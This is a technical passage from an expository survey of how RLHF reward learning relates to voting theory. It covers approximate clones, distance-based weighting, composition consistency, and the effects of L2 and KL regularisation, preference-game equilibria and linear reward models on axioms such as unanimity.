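### Exact and approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues describe each response by a vector of features, such as an embedding. Two responses with the same vector are exact clones, and in this model every annotator values them equally. A developer can deal with exact clones by merging them before fitting.

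When merging clones, the developer must change the weights as well as the labels. If the developer pools all the labels for c and c′ and then fits as usual, c still takes part in twice as many comparisons as before, and b still comes first. Instead, the developer must average the labels on each pair into a single share and give every pair of distinct responses equal weight. Maximal lotteries and some ranking rules don't need this step because exact clones do not affect them.

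Exact copies are easy to find but rare in generated text. Approximate clones are responses whose vectors lie close together, such as two descriptions that differ by a synonym. Merging all responses within a fixed distance of each other would create a sudden change at the cut-off, where a pair just inside counts as one response and a pair just outside counts as two.

Procaccia and colleagues instead ask for a gradual change. A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever we add a response x′ within ε of an existing response x,

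- the new rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ, and
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition requires representative data, meaning that the observed win shares equal the population's. In a small sample, the labels on a copy add evidence about the original, so it may be right for them to change the rewards. The ordinary fit fails the definition even with representative data, because the duplicate of c is at distance zero from c and still changes the rewards by a fixed amount.

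The definition guarantees stable rewards but not a stable winner. Delemazure shows why requiring a stable winner would be too much, using a different notion of approximate clones, in which all but a small share of annotators rank the two responses next to each other. Suppose k annotators rank X, Y, Z, another k rank Z, Y, X, and one ranks X, Z, Y. Every annotator ranks Y next to Z, and all but the last rank X next to Y. X beats both Y and Z by one vote, and Z beats Y by one vote.

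- If X wins, removing it should make its near-clone Y the winner, but Z beats Y.
- If Y wins, removing it should make Z the winner, but X beats Z.
- If Z wins, removing it should make Y the winner, but X beats Y.

Every rule that follows the majority when two responses remain violates this condition, however large k is. The three responses are almost tied, so a tiny change can reverse their order. In reward learning with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.01, even a change of 0.05 in the gap between two rewards changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A method can therefore be robust in the sense of Procaccia and colleagues and still produce a very different policy after a near-copy is added to the data.

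Delemazure measured how often clones change the result in the profiles of model-written statements. Borda's rule passed the test on 91% of the 1,240 pairs of exact clones. On pairs that one of the five people had separated, it passed 71% of the time, compared with 83% and 85% for two rules that exact clones cannot affect. The groups and the lists of statements were small, so the rates might be quite different for a prompt with a hundred responses.

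### Weights from nearest neighbours

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. They choose a reference space S that contains the feature vectors and assign every point of S to its nearest response. The weight w(y) is the fraction of S assigned to y, with ties split equally.

Their illustration places responses at three corners of the unit square, then adds a fourth response close to the corner (1, 1).

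| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | none | 0.395 |

The two neighbours now have a total weight of 0.420, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. Equal weights would have raised that corner's total from a third to a half.

The weighted fit minimises

L(r) = −Σ w(y)w(z)P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y)r(y)²,

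where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero and dividing by w(y) gives

Σ w(z)P(y ≻ z) = λr(y) + Σ w(z)σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the weighted win rate of y, and the fitted rewards rank responses by this rate for the same reason as in the ordinary fit. This is still Borda's rule, with the weights w in place of the comparison distribution D. If the responses are spread evenly enough for all the weights to be equal, the weighted fit gives the same order as the ordinary fit.

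The proof of robustness assumes that each annotator's reward changes by at most some constant K per unit of distance, so that near-copies have similar win shares. It breaks the addition of x′ into three changes:

1. Change the weights of the old responses to their new values, and give x the combined weight of x and x′. If x′ is close to x, these changes are small.
2. Split the weight of x between x and x′, treating x′ as an exact copy. As shown above, this changes no rewards.
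3. Replace the win shares of x′ with its true ones, which are close to those of x.

It remains to show that small changes in weights and shares cause only small changes in rewards. Let y be the response whose reward rises most, by an amount Δ. Then y's lead over every other response has grown or stayed the same, so the fitted model predicts at least as large a share for y in each comparison as before. The win-rate equation then implies that λΔ is at most the total change in the weights plus the largest change in a win share. The same argument limits the largest fall. Procaccia and colleagues instead use the curvature of the loss to get a bound that grows with the square root of the distance.

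The guarantee can be weak when λ is small. On the unit square, the weight changes in step 1 add up to 0.09 when the copy is 0.1 away from the original. With λ = 0.1, the guarantee then allows rewards to change by up to 0.9. When the copy is 0.01 away, the weight changes add up to about 0.01, and the limit falls to about 0.1. Step 3 adds to both limits.

### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers, each focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators. There were three types of annotator, whose preferences formed the same cyclic pattern as in the counterexample.

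| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topic of each answer at random from the three. For the second, they added a fourth topic, restaurants, which raised the share of answers about food or eating out from a third to about half. They then trained small neural networks to predict rewards from the answers' embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs.

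With the ordinary fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. The counterexample predicts this reversal, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. With the weighted fit, the average rewards of the three topics were roughly the same in both datasets.

The test is a useful addition to the theorem, which assumes that the win shares are known for every pair. In the test, each answer appeared in a single comparison, so the networks had to generalise from similar answers. But the test covers one prompt, and the researchers chose the topics and the annotators' tastes to make cloning matter. They say that it does not show how common the problem is, and that ordinary answers to the request might not divide so sharply into topics. Some developers would also want the added answers to count separately, because they were new answers on similar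 subjects, such as a description of Paris restaurants, rather than paraphrases of the old ones.

### What the designer has to choose

To use the weighted fit, the designer must choose an embedding, a way of measuring distance, and the reference space S. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee holds only relative to the geometry these choices define. The designer has to decide when two responses count as close, but no longer has to detect duplicates.

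Those choices can decide which response comes first. Suppose the embedding puts R at (0, 0), G at (1, 0) and B at (1, 1). If S is the unit square, G has a weight of 0.25, which is more than a fifth, so R ranks above B. If S extends one unit further to the left, all the added points are closest to R, and the weights become 0.6875 for R, 0.125 for G and 0.1875 for B. G's weight is now below a fifth, so B ranks above R, although the responses, the annotators and the distances between responses are the same.

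There is no obvious way to choose S for text. The Paris study used the unit cube in the space of embeddings. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that this cube may contain many points that do not correspond to any reasonable answer. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed answers, and romance again came first in both datasets.

The guarantee also depends on the embedding. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose might have almost the same embedding, yet annotators may rank them far apart. The constant K is then very large, and the theorem guarantees stability only for copies very close to the original.

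Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the weights themselves because near-copies can get very unequal ones. In an example on the unit square, the copy gets 0.395 and the original 0.025. Moving the copy to a distance of 0.01 makes the imbalance worse, with about 0.377 for the copy and 0.0025 for the original, but if the two coincide, they suddenly get 0.1875 each. With known win shares this hardly affects the other rewards, because they depend only on the pair's total weight. With limited data it matters more, because almost all the pair's weight rests on the labels of one copy. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that someone could plant a near-copy to draw weight away from the original.

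They propose a different method, which they developed for combining the tasks in a benchmark. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each item, pick random points from the region the balls cover, and split each point's weight equally among the items whose balls contain it. Averaging over a range of radii then makes the weights vary smoothly. Isolated items get equal weights, near-copies get nearly equal shares, and the method needs no reference space. In the running example, R, G and the whole cluster of Bs would each get about a third of the weight if they were far enough apart, so R would stay first. The designer still has to choose the embedding, the distance and the radii.

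Berriaud and Wattenhofer conclude that a weighting which treats symmetric positions alike cannot both keep every cluster's total weight stable and always give near-copies nearly equal weights. Suppose one response is far from a cluster of two near-copies, u and v. It seems fair to give the distant response 1/2 and the near-copies 1/4 each. If we add a copy of v that is much closer to v than u is, v and its copy should share v's weight and get 1/8 each. But if the three were equally far apart, symmetry would give them 1/6 each. As the cluster shrinks, all three become nearly identical in both cases, yet their weights stay at 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in the first case and 1/6 each in the second.

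### Which clone should win?

Gilbert Laffond and colleagues introduced composition consistency in 1996. Unlike independence of clones, it determines which member of a winning set of clones should win. Berker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of 12 voters.

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, B, C | 3 |
| A2, A1, B, C | 2 |
| B, C, A2, A1 | 4 |
| C, A2, A1, B | 3 |

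A1 and A2 are clones. Instant runoff, which is independent of clones, eliminates A2 first and then C. A1 then beats B by 8 votes to 4, even though 9 of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1.

To test composition consistency, we replace each set of clones with a single candidate and apply the rule. If a set wins, we apply the rule again to its members alone. The rule is composition-consistent if this always gives the same result as applying it directly to the full profile. Here instant runoff chooses A1 when applied directly. In two steps, it chooses the A set and then A2, by 9 to 3, so it is not composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones. This example shows that the converse is false, since instant runoff is independent of clones.

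Borda's rule fails both conditions on the same profile. Without A2, A1 and B tie on 13 points and C has 10. Adding A2 turns the tie into a win for the A set, because A2 gets 22 points, while B and C get 17 each and A1 gets 16.

A voting rule can be independent of clones and still pick the wrong version of the right answer. This matters for a language model because two versions of an answer can differ in a detail that annotators care about, such as a factual error.

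Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any neutral voting rule into a composition-consistent one. They arrange the sets of clones, which may be nested, in a tree and apply the rule from the top down. In the running example, the converted Borda rule first compares B with the set containing R and G, and B wins by 3 to 2. The conversion preserves anonymity and Condorcet consistency, but it can destroy monotonicity, because moving a response up in one ranking may break up a set of clones.

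Independence of clones would be hard to use in reward learning. Pooled labels do not show which responses are clones. For example, if half of the annotators rank X, Z, Y and half rank Y, Z, X, then X and Y have the same win share against Z, although they are not clones because everyone puts Z between them. Two responses also stop being clones if even one annotator ranks another response between them. And a reward model has to rank all the responses, but Berker and colleagues prove that no ranking rule that treats all annotators alike can satisfy their version of composition consistency for rankings.

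### Adding clones on purpose

If clones can change a result, someone may add them to change it. Tideman recalled winning a school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend. Berker and colleagues note that adding clones is even easier when the candidates are drafts of a text, since anyone can submit a draft with a few words changed, or AI models on a public leaderboard, where a company can enter a slightly retuned version. They report that Edith Elkind and colleagues showed in 2011 that it is computationally easy to work out how to change an election by cloning under many common voting rules.

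In reward learning, whoever supplies the responses can raise y above z by adding enough copies of a third response x that y beats more often than z does. If all pairs are compared equally often, each copy increases y's total relative to z's by P(y ≻ x) − P(z ≻ x). In the counterexample, a leads b by 0.09 and each copy of c raises b by 0.19 relative to a, so one copy is enough. The manipulator does not have to write anything in favour of b or give a false label, and the annotators can answer every question honestly.

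The filler must be a response against which y and z perform differently, as R and B do against G. Nonsense would not work, because all the serious responses would beat it about equally often and so gain the same amount. Weighting by distance makes close copies of an effective filler nearly useless to a manipulator. It protects less against rewrites that move the filler to a new part of the embedding space without changing how annotators judge it.

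## Whether regularisation repairs the failures

Almost every RLHF pipeline uses regularisation, an extra term in a training objective that penalises extreme solutions. An L2 penalty keeps the rewards close to zero while the developer fits them. Later, when the developer trains the policy, a KL penalty keeps it close to the base policy. Most of Borda's failures described so far arose in fits without either penalty, so adding them might remove some of the failures.

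### The L2 penalty

Suppose the developer compares all pairs of m responses equally often and minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs. As in the fit without a penalty, each opponent z contributes σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) to the derivative with respect to r(y). The penalty contributes λr(y). Setting the total to zero gives

Σ P(y ≻ z) = λr(y) + Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

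Now count a response's comparison with itself as half a win on both sides and divide by m:

average win rate of y = (λ/m)r(y) + fitted average win rate of y.

Procaccia and colleagues state this identity with λ in place of λ/m, which only changes the scale of the penalty.

The proof for the ordinary fit then works here too, because the right side is still an increasing function f of r(y), the same for every response, and the penalty only makes it steeper. The reward therefore ranks the responses in Borda's order for every λ above zero.

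In the running example, two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G, so the observed wins are 1.4 for R, 1.2 for B and 0.4 for G. Solving the equations for several values of λ gives these rewards.

| λ | R | B | G | Lead of R over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.617 | 0.312 | −0.929 | 0.305 |
| 0.1 | 0.516 | 0.259 | −0.776 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.115 | −0.346 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.019 | −0.056 | 0.019 |

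The first row is the earlier solution, shifted so that the rewards add up to zero, as they always do with a penalty. The gaps shrink as λ grows, but the order stays R, B, G. When λ is very large, all the fitted shares are close to one half and the rewards become proportional to the Borda scores minus their average, so a heavy penalty, if anything, makes the fit more like Borda's rule.

Regularisation therefore repairs none of the three kinds of failure. B beats both rivals in a majority vote but still comes second. If we remove G, B leads R by 0.133 at λ = 1, although no annotator has changed their order. In the clone counterexample of Procaccia and colleagues, adding a copy of c moves the top reward from a to b. At λ = 1, a leads b by about 0.05 before the copy is added and trails by about 0.05 afterwards. A larger λ shrinks that change, but it also shrinks the differences between all the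 other rewards.

The penalty does guarantee a unique finite solution. The data part of the loss is convex, and adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. The penalty is strictly convex, which makes the solution unique, and it also stops rewards from growing without limit. If only the two annotators who rank R, G, B had taken part, the loss without the penalty would have no minimum. With λ = 1, the rewards would be about 0.59 for R, 0 for G and −0.59 for B.

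Early stopping also keeps rewards finite, and it preserves the order if training starts with all rewards at zero and follows the gradient in very small steps. Whenever two responses have equal rewards, their fitted win rates are equal too, so the reward of the response with more observed wins grows faster. That reward therefore moves ahead at the start and stays ahead.

### Uneven comparisons

The proof requires complete data and equal sampling. Without them, an L2 penalty can change the ranking, but the change has no basis in voting theory.

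In the incomplete dataset described earlier, 90% prefer X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z, and nobody compares X with Z. The ordinary fit ranks Y above Z because it adjusts for Y having faced a stronger opponent, X. Adding a penalty of weight λ to the same summed loss puts Z above Y once λ exceeds about 0.35. The penalty weakens that adjustment, and in this case the resulting ranking contradicts the only direct comparison of Y and Z.

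Unequal sampling has a similar effect. If responses come from a comparison distribution D and the loss is an average over pairs, the identity becomes

Borda(y) = λr(y)/D(y) + fitted win rate of y.

The penalty term now depends on D(y), so no single function f links scores to rewards. Rarely sampled responses contribute little to the data part of the loss, so the penalty holds their rewards closer to zero. Suppose the developer in the running example samples R a sixth of the time, B half the time and G a third. R has the higher Borda score, 0.617 against 0.550, but B has the higher reward whenever λ exceeds about 0.25, which happens to agree with the majority. With sampling rates of 65% for R, 20% for B and 15% for G, B has the higher Borda score, but a heavy penalty puts R first. In both cases the penalty favours the response that the developer sampled more often.

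Multiplying each r(y)² in the penalty by D(y) restores both the single function f and the order of the weighted Borda scores. The distance-weighted fit of Procaccia and colleagues includes this correction.

In practice the penalty usually applies to a model's parameters instead of its rewards. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives the corresponding identity for a linear model. If a vector α describes each comparison, μ is the observed share and the model predicts σ(α·θ), then a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ‖² gives

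E[(μ − σ(α·θ))α] = ρθ.

This reduces to the identity above when each response has its own parameter. If responses share parameters, it constrains combinations of win rates, and the proof about the order no longer applies.

### The KL penalty

For one prompt and a fixed reward, the developer chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_base(y)),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The solution is the policy already used to explain DPO:

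π*(y) = π_base(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy. (Halpern and colleagues write the exponent as βr(y), so their β is the inverse of the one here and a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

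The relative probability of two responses is

π*(R)/π*(B) = (π_base(R)/π_base(B)) × exp((r(R) − r(B))/β).

In the running example, R's unpenalised reward is 0.305 higher than B's. If the base policy is uniform, the first factor is 1 and the second is above 1 for every β, so no KL penalty puts B ahead of R.

Now suppose the base policy gives R and G a probability of 25% each and B 50%.

| β | R | B | G |
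|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| 0.44 | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% |

B leads when exp(0.305/β) is less than 2, which means β above about 0.44, or below about 2.3 in the notation of Halpern and colleagues. This lead comes from the base policy, not from the fact that the majority also prefers B. With the same annotators, a base policy that favoured R by two to one would put R ahead instead, and by a wider margin. A strong enough prior can override even unanimous annotators, as in the DPO example, where G stayed more likely than R at β = 1.

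The two penalties interact. With β = 0.3 and the base policy in the table, the unpenalised reward makes R the most likely answer. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 keeps the rewards in the same order but cuts R's lead to 0.115. That is too small to outweigh the higher probability the base policy gives B, so users see B most often instead.

If the developer also samples the comparisons from the base policy, that policy influences the result twice. G then makes up only a quarter of the samples and B makes up half. R's fitted lead falls from 0.305 to about 0.106, and B remains the most likely answer until β drops to about 0.15. Sampling the comparisons from a different distribution has its own drawback, since *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traces the worst welfare losses under a KL penalty to a mismatch between the comparison distribution and the base policy.

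### Third responses and clones under a KL penalty

For fixed rewards, the ratio of R's probability to B's in the formula above does not depend on G, so the policy satisfies Luce's condition. But the rewards change if the developer removes G and fits them again. B's reward then exceeds R's by 0.405, and with a uniform base policy and β = 1, the ratio falls from 1.36 to 0.67.

Clones work the same way. Suppose a response c has base probability q, and a paraphrase c′ takes part of it, so that the two have q between them. If both have the reward r(c), their total weight before normalisation is

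π_base(c) exp(r(c)/β) + π_base(c′) exp(r(c)/β) = q exp(r(c)/β),

which is what c had alone. The group's total probability doesn't change, and neither does any other response's.

This protection covers only the policy step. The clone counterexample shows this with a base policy that gives a, b and c a third each and then splits c's third between two identical versions. If the developer compares all the listed responses equally often, adding the copy shifts the rewards. At β = 0.1, the probability of a falls from 72% to 25%, while b's rises from 22% to 68%. The two versions of c together stay at about 7%, so their total is a poor guide to whether the copy did harm.

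If the developer instead samples comparisons from the base policy, the copies only split c's share of the comparisons, so the rewards don't change, as shown earlier. Exact copies then have no effect on the pipeline as a whole.

### A KL penalty on a preference game

Some newer methods skip the reward model and treat training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy and draws a response from it, and the payoff is the probability that a random annotator prefers that player's response to the other's. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching policies. Without a KL penalty, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which gives a strict Condorcet winner probability one. Practical versions apply a KL penalty to each player, and according to Halpern and colleagues the resulting game has a unique equilibrium.

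Its form follows from the previous calculation. Let π* be the equilibrium, and let W(y) be the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from π*. A player facing π* has to maximise

Σ π(y)W(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_base(y)),

which is the earlier problem with W in place of r. Therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(W(y)/β).

W(y) is a Borda score whose comparison distribution is the trained policy. It lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential factor lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Every response the base policy can produce therefore keeps a positive probability, and a Condorcet winner can have probability one only if the base policy produces nothing else.

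The running example with a uniform base policy shows how the equilibrium changes as the penalty weakens.

| β | R | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 35.9% | 27.0% |
| 0.43 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 64.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.05 | 14.6% | 82.8% | 2.6% |

R comes first under a strong penalty, even though B is the Condorcet winner and the base policy is uniform. As found earlier, R has a higher Borda score than B only when G makes up more than a fifth of the comparison distribution, which here is the policy itself. As the penalty weakens, the policy produces G less often, and B takes the lead once G's share drops below a fifth. When a reward model is fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, changes in the policy don't affect the Borda scores, so no value of β put B first with a uniform base policy.

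A very strong penalty keeps π* close to the base policy, so W(y) is close to the Borda score measured against the base policy. The preference game differs from Borda's rule only when the penalty is weak enough for π* to move away from the base policy.

Regularisation also moves the solution away from the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. At β = 0.1, a policy that always answered B would beat π* in 53.6% of comparisons, whereas no policy beats the unpenalised equilibrium in more than half. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this kind of bias unavoidable for algorithms that rely on regularisation, and propose one that converges without regularisation.

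### Which axioms the penalised equilibrium satisfies

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner (the equilibrium of the preference game), while Borda's rule still fails key axioms when regularised. It presents this as a principled reason to prefer algorithms based on the game. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) report that Ezgi Korkmaz proved that the KL-penalised equilibrium satisfies IIA, population consistency, a weakened Pareto property and approximate strategy-proofness. They add that these results do not hold for every strongly convex regulariser.

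These names cover several possible definitions, and the formula for π* settles which of the common ones can hold.

Population consistency extends reinforcement to randomised rules. It requires that if two separate groups of annotators lead to the same policy, merging the groups leads to that policy too. The equilibrium has this property when the base policy and β stay the same. For each group, log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) equals W(y)/β plus a constant. Merging the groups averages their values of W(y), so π* still satisfies the equation. Since the equilibrium is unique, π* is the merged group's policy.

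The usual Pareto condition for randomised rules gives probability zero to any response that everyone likes less than some other response. A KL penalty makes this impossible, because no response loses all its probability. A weaker condition does hold. If every annotator prefers y to z and has transitive preferences, the argument that proved unanimity for Borda's rule gives

W(y) − W(z) ≥ (π*(y) + π*(z))/2.

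Training therefore raises the probability of y relative to z, compared with the base policy, but z may still be more likely than y if the base policy strongly favours z.

IIA is harder to interpret because the equilibrium's probabilities violate all three conditions that share the name. With a uniform base policy and β = 1, R is slightly more likely than B. Removing G makes B more likely than R, by 52.5% to 47.5%, which violates removal stability and Luce's condition. Arrow's condition also fails, because B comes first if the two annotators who rank R, G, B switch to R, B, G, even though nobody has changed their order of R and B. Korkmaz's result must therefore concern a different condition. One condition that does hold applies to policies instead of responses. The winner between two policies in the penalised game depends only on the base policy and on how annotators compare the responses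 those two policies produce.

A rule is approximately strategy-proof if nobody can gain more than a small amount by misreporting. The penalty helps here because it limits how far one person can move the policy. Ma and colleagues prove that, for smooth and strongly convex penalties, the change in the equilibrium is at most the change in the payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty. Their theorem does not strictly cover the KL penalty, whose slope is infinite where a probability reaches zero, but the same argument works because the equilibrium never reaches that point. One of n annotators can change each share P(y ≻ z) by at most 1/n, which moves at most 1/(2nβ) of the total probability. If a person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, their gain from a false report has the same limit. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.005 for 1,000 annotators, but for five annotators it is 1, which gives no protection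 because no gain can exceed 1 anyway.

The same stability fixes the unpenalised game's sensitivity to near-ties. In an example from Ma and colleagues, two responses are nearly tied, and without the penalty an arbitrarily small change in preferences moves all the probability from one to the other. With the penalty, a uniform base policy and β = 0.1, a change in a response's support from 50.1% to 49.9% moves its probability only from about 50.2% to 49.8%.

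Regularisation also helps with approximate clones, which Halpern and colleagues note can affect a maximal lottery however close the copies are. Under a KL penalty, an exact copy that splits its original's base probability leaves the rest of the equilibrium unchanged. If the copy's win shares differ from the original's by at most ε, the extra change in the probabilities, summed over all responses, is at most ε/β, so it vanishes as the copy gets closer to the original. This repair depends on the base policy dividing its probability between the versions, and it becomes weak when β is small.

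A different penalty can change these conclusions. Suppose we replace the KL penalty with a penalty of (κ/2)Σπ(y)² on each player. If both players always answer B, a player's marginal payoff is 0.5 − κ from B and 0.4 from R or G. Always answering B is an equilibrium for any κ up to 0.1, so a squared penalty can give the Condorcet winner probability one. Ma and colleagues use a penalty of this kind, with an added penalty for each option, when they evaluate AI agents. They count every agent with positive probability as a winner, which would be useless with a KL penalty because every agent would win.

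### Penalties and reweighting

An L2 penalty leaves the observed win rates unchanged, but reweighting the comparisons changes them and therefore changes the voting rule. In the running example, cutting G's weight to a tenth and weighting the penalty to match puts B above R for every λ.

The distance-weighted fit depends on its weights for robustness to clones, but it remains a form of Borda's rule and can still override a majority. Moving to a different rule means changing the labels or the data part of the loss. Fitting to majority labels gives Copeland's rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) instead changes the loss, using differentiable losses whose optimal rewards correspond to other classical rules, including Copeland's and Kemeny's.

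## When a reward model that must generalise breaks unanimity

If each response's reward can be set independently and annotators' preferences are transitive, reward learning never ranks z above y when everyone prefers y. But a deployed reward model also has to score new responses and prompts, so it computes every reward from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues prove that sharing parameters is enough to break unanimity.

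### One weight vector for every response

Halpern and colleagues describe a simple way to build a reward model. The developer removes the final layer of a pretrained language model and uses the numbers it then produces for a prompt and response as features. A single layer of weights, trained on comparisons, turns the features into a reward. If the features φ(y) stay fixed, the reward is

r(y) = θ·φ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y),

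and training can change only the d weights in θ. Ge and colleagues call aggregation under this restriction linear social choice. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, with weights of their own.

Requiring the reward model to generalise rules out many rankings. A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it without ties. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the reward must rise or fall with that feature, so only two of the six possible rankings are feasible. Ge and colleagues therefore require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority ranking is feasible.

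As noted earlier, a fit with shared parameters matches win rates only in certain combinations. For linear rewards without a penalty, there is one equation per feature:

Σ (P(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))) × (φ(y) − φ(z)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs. Errors on different pairs can cancel, and a pair with nearly identical features hardly affects the sum, however badly the model predicts it.

The restriction to linear rewards has no effect when there are few responses. If m responses are in general position and m is at most d + 1, where d is the number of features, a linear reward can give them any values, so the fit is the same as with free rewards. With 768 features, this holds for up to 769 responses. But the same weights apply to every prompt in the training set, which usually contains far more responses than that.

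### The counterexample

The theorem covers rules that choose the θ that minimises the sum of a loss ℓ(r(z) − r(y)) over every annotator who prefers y to z. The Bradley–Terry model uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Ge and colleagues prove that such a rule violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency on some profile if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. Logistic, exponential and hinge losses meet these conditions.

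The example has three responses and a slightly shifted copy of each. Group 1 contains 60% of the annotators and uses the weights (1, 1). Group 2 contains the other 40% and uses (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | (2 − ε, 1) | 3 − ε | −2 + ε |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | (1 − ε, 1) | 2 − ε | −1 + ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
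| c′ | (−ε, δε) | (δ − 1)ε | ε |

The example works only if everyone prefers c′ to c, and group 1 does so only if δ is greater than 1. The published proof has a sign error here: it takes δ between 0 and 1 and gives the value to group 1 as (1 − δ)ε, but with such a δ group 1 prefers c. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* also notes that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that the theorem still holds once this is corrected. One way to get the intended ranking is to give group 1 the weights (1, K) with K above 1/δ. For the Bradley–Terry loss, setting δ = 2 is simpler.

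Suppose first that ε is so small that each copy practically coincides with its original. Group 1 ranks a, b, c and group 2 ranks c, b, a, so the split is 60 to 40 on every pair. If we set r(c) = 0, the symmetry of the profile makes r(a) twice r(b), and the win-rate equation for a is

σ(r(b)) + σ(2r(b)) = 1.2.

The solution is r(b) ≈ 0.27 and r(a) ≈ 0.54. The features then give the weights θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) ≈ 0.27 and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a) = 0. c′ is better than c only on the second feature, which has zero weight, so the reward of c′ is −0.27ε, below that of c.

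With ε = 0.01, the weights move to about (0.26, 0.02). The reward of c′ is then about −0.002, which is still below zero even though every annotator prefers c′ to c. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because group 1's ranking is both the majority ranking and feasible.

The reversal involves two very similar responses and disappears once ε exceeds about 0.04. Correcting it at ε = 0.01 would raise the total loss by only about 0.002, from roughly 10.2. But a reversal can also occur at the top of the ranking. If we shift a′ by (−ε, 2ε) and c′ by (−ε, 0) instead, everyone prefers a′ to a, but for small ε the fit ranks a first.

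### A limited budget

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using an example with only one annotator, so there is no disagreement. The annotator's weights are (ε, 1), and the responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the annotator values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 0.009, and so ranks them a, c, b.

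If θ must have length 1, the best θ is about (1, 0.004), which ranks the options in the order a, b, c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, whose features are far from those of b and c, and a larger θ₁ lowers the loss on both comparisons. The third compares c with b, and their feature difference is only (−0.01, 0.01), so its loss stays close to log 2 for any θ of length 1. The total loss is about 1.32, compared with 1.98 for the annotator's own weights rescaled to length 1.

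Hollender and Kraiczy liken the limit on θ's length to a budget. Comparisons with long feature differences, or in directions that occur often, most influence how the fit allocates it. Without this limit, the fit could multiply the annotator's own weights by a huge number and bring all three losses close to zero.

An L2 penalty on the weights has the same effect as the limit on length. In this example, a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ‖² with ρ ≈ 0.53 produces the weights above, so regularisation can create a violation of unanimity. The six-response example has no explicit limit, but the two groups disagree about most pairs. A long θ would make near-certain predictions on those pairs and incur a large loss from whichever group it contradicts.

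### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters most when the annotators are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large groups of people rarely all agree. They also reduce the counterexample to four responses, and the version below follows their pattern with rounded numbers.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 |
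| v′ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| w | 1.5 | −2 |
| x | 1.9 | −2.8 |

The response v′ is both more helpful and more harmless than v. Two annotators judge only by helpfulness and one only by harmlessness, so all three prefer v′. But the fitted Bradley–Terry weights are about −0.7 for helpfulness and −0.8 for harmlessness, so the reward falls when a response improves in both respects, and v′ ranks below v. The fitted reward still ranks x first and w second, as the majority does. Similarly, when two features in a regression are strongly correlated, as they are here, the model can predict well even though individual weights have the wrong sign.

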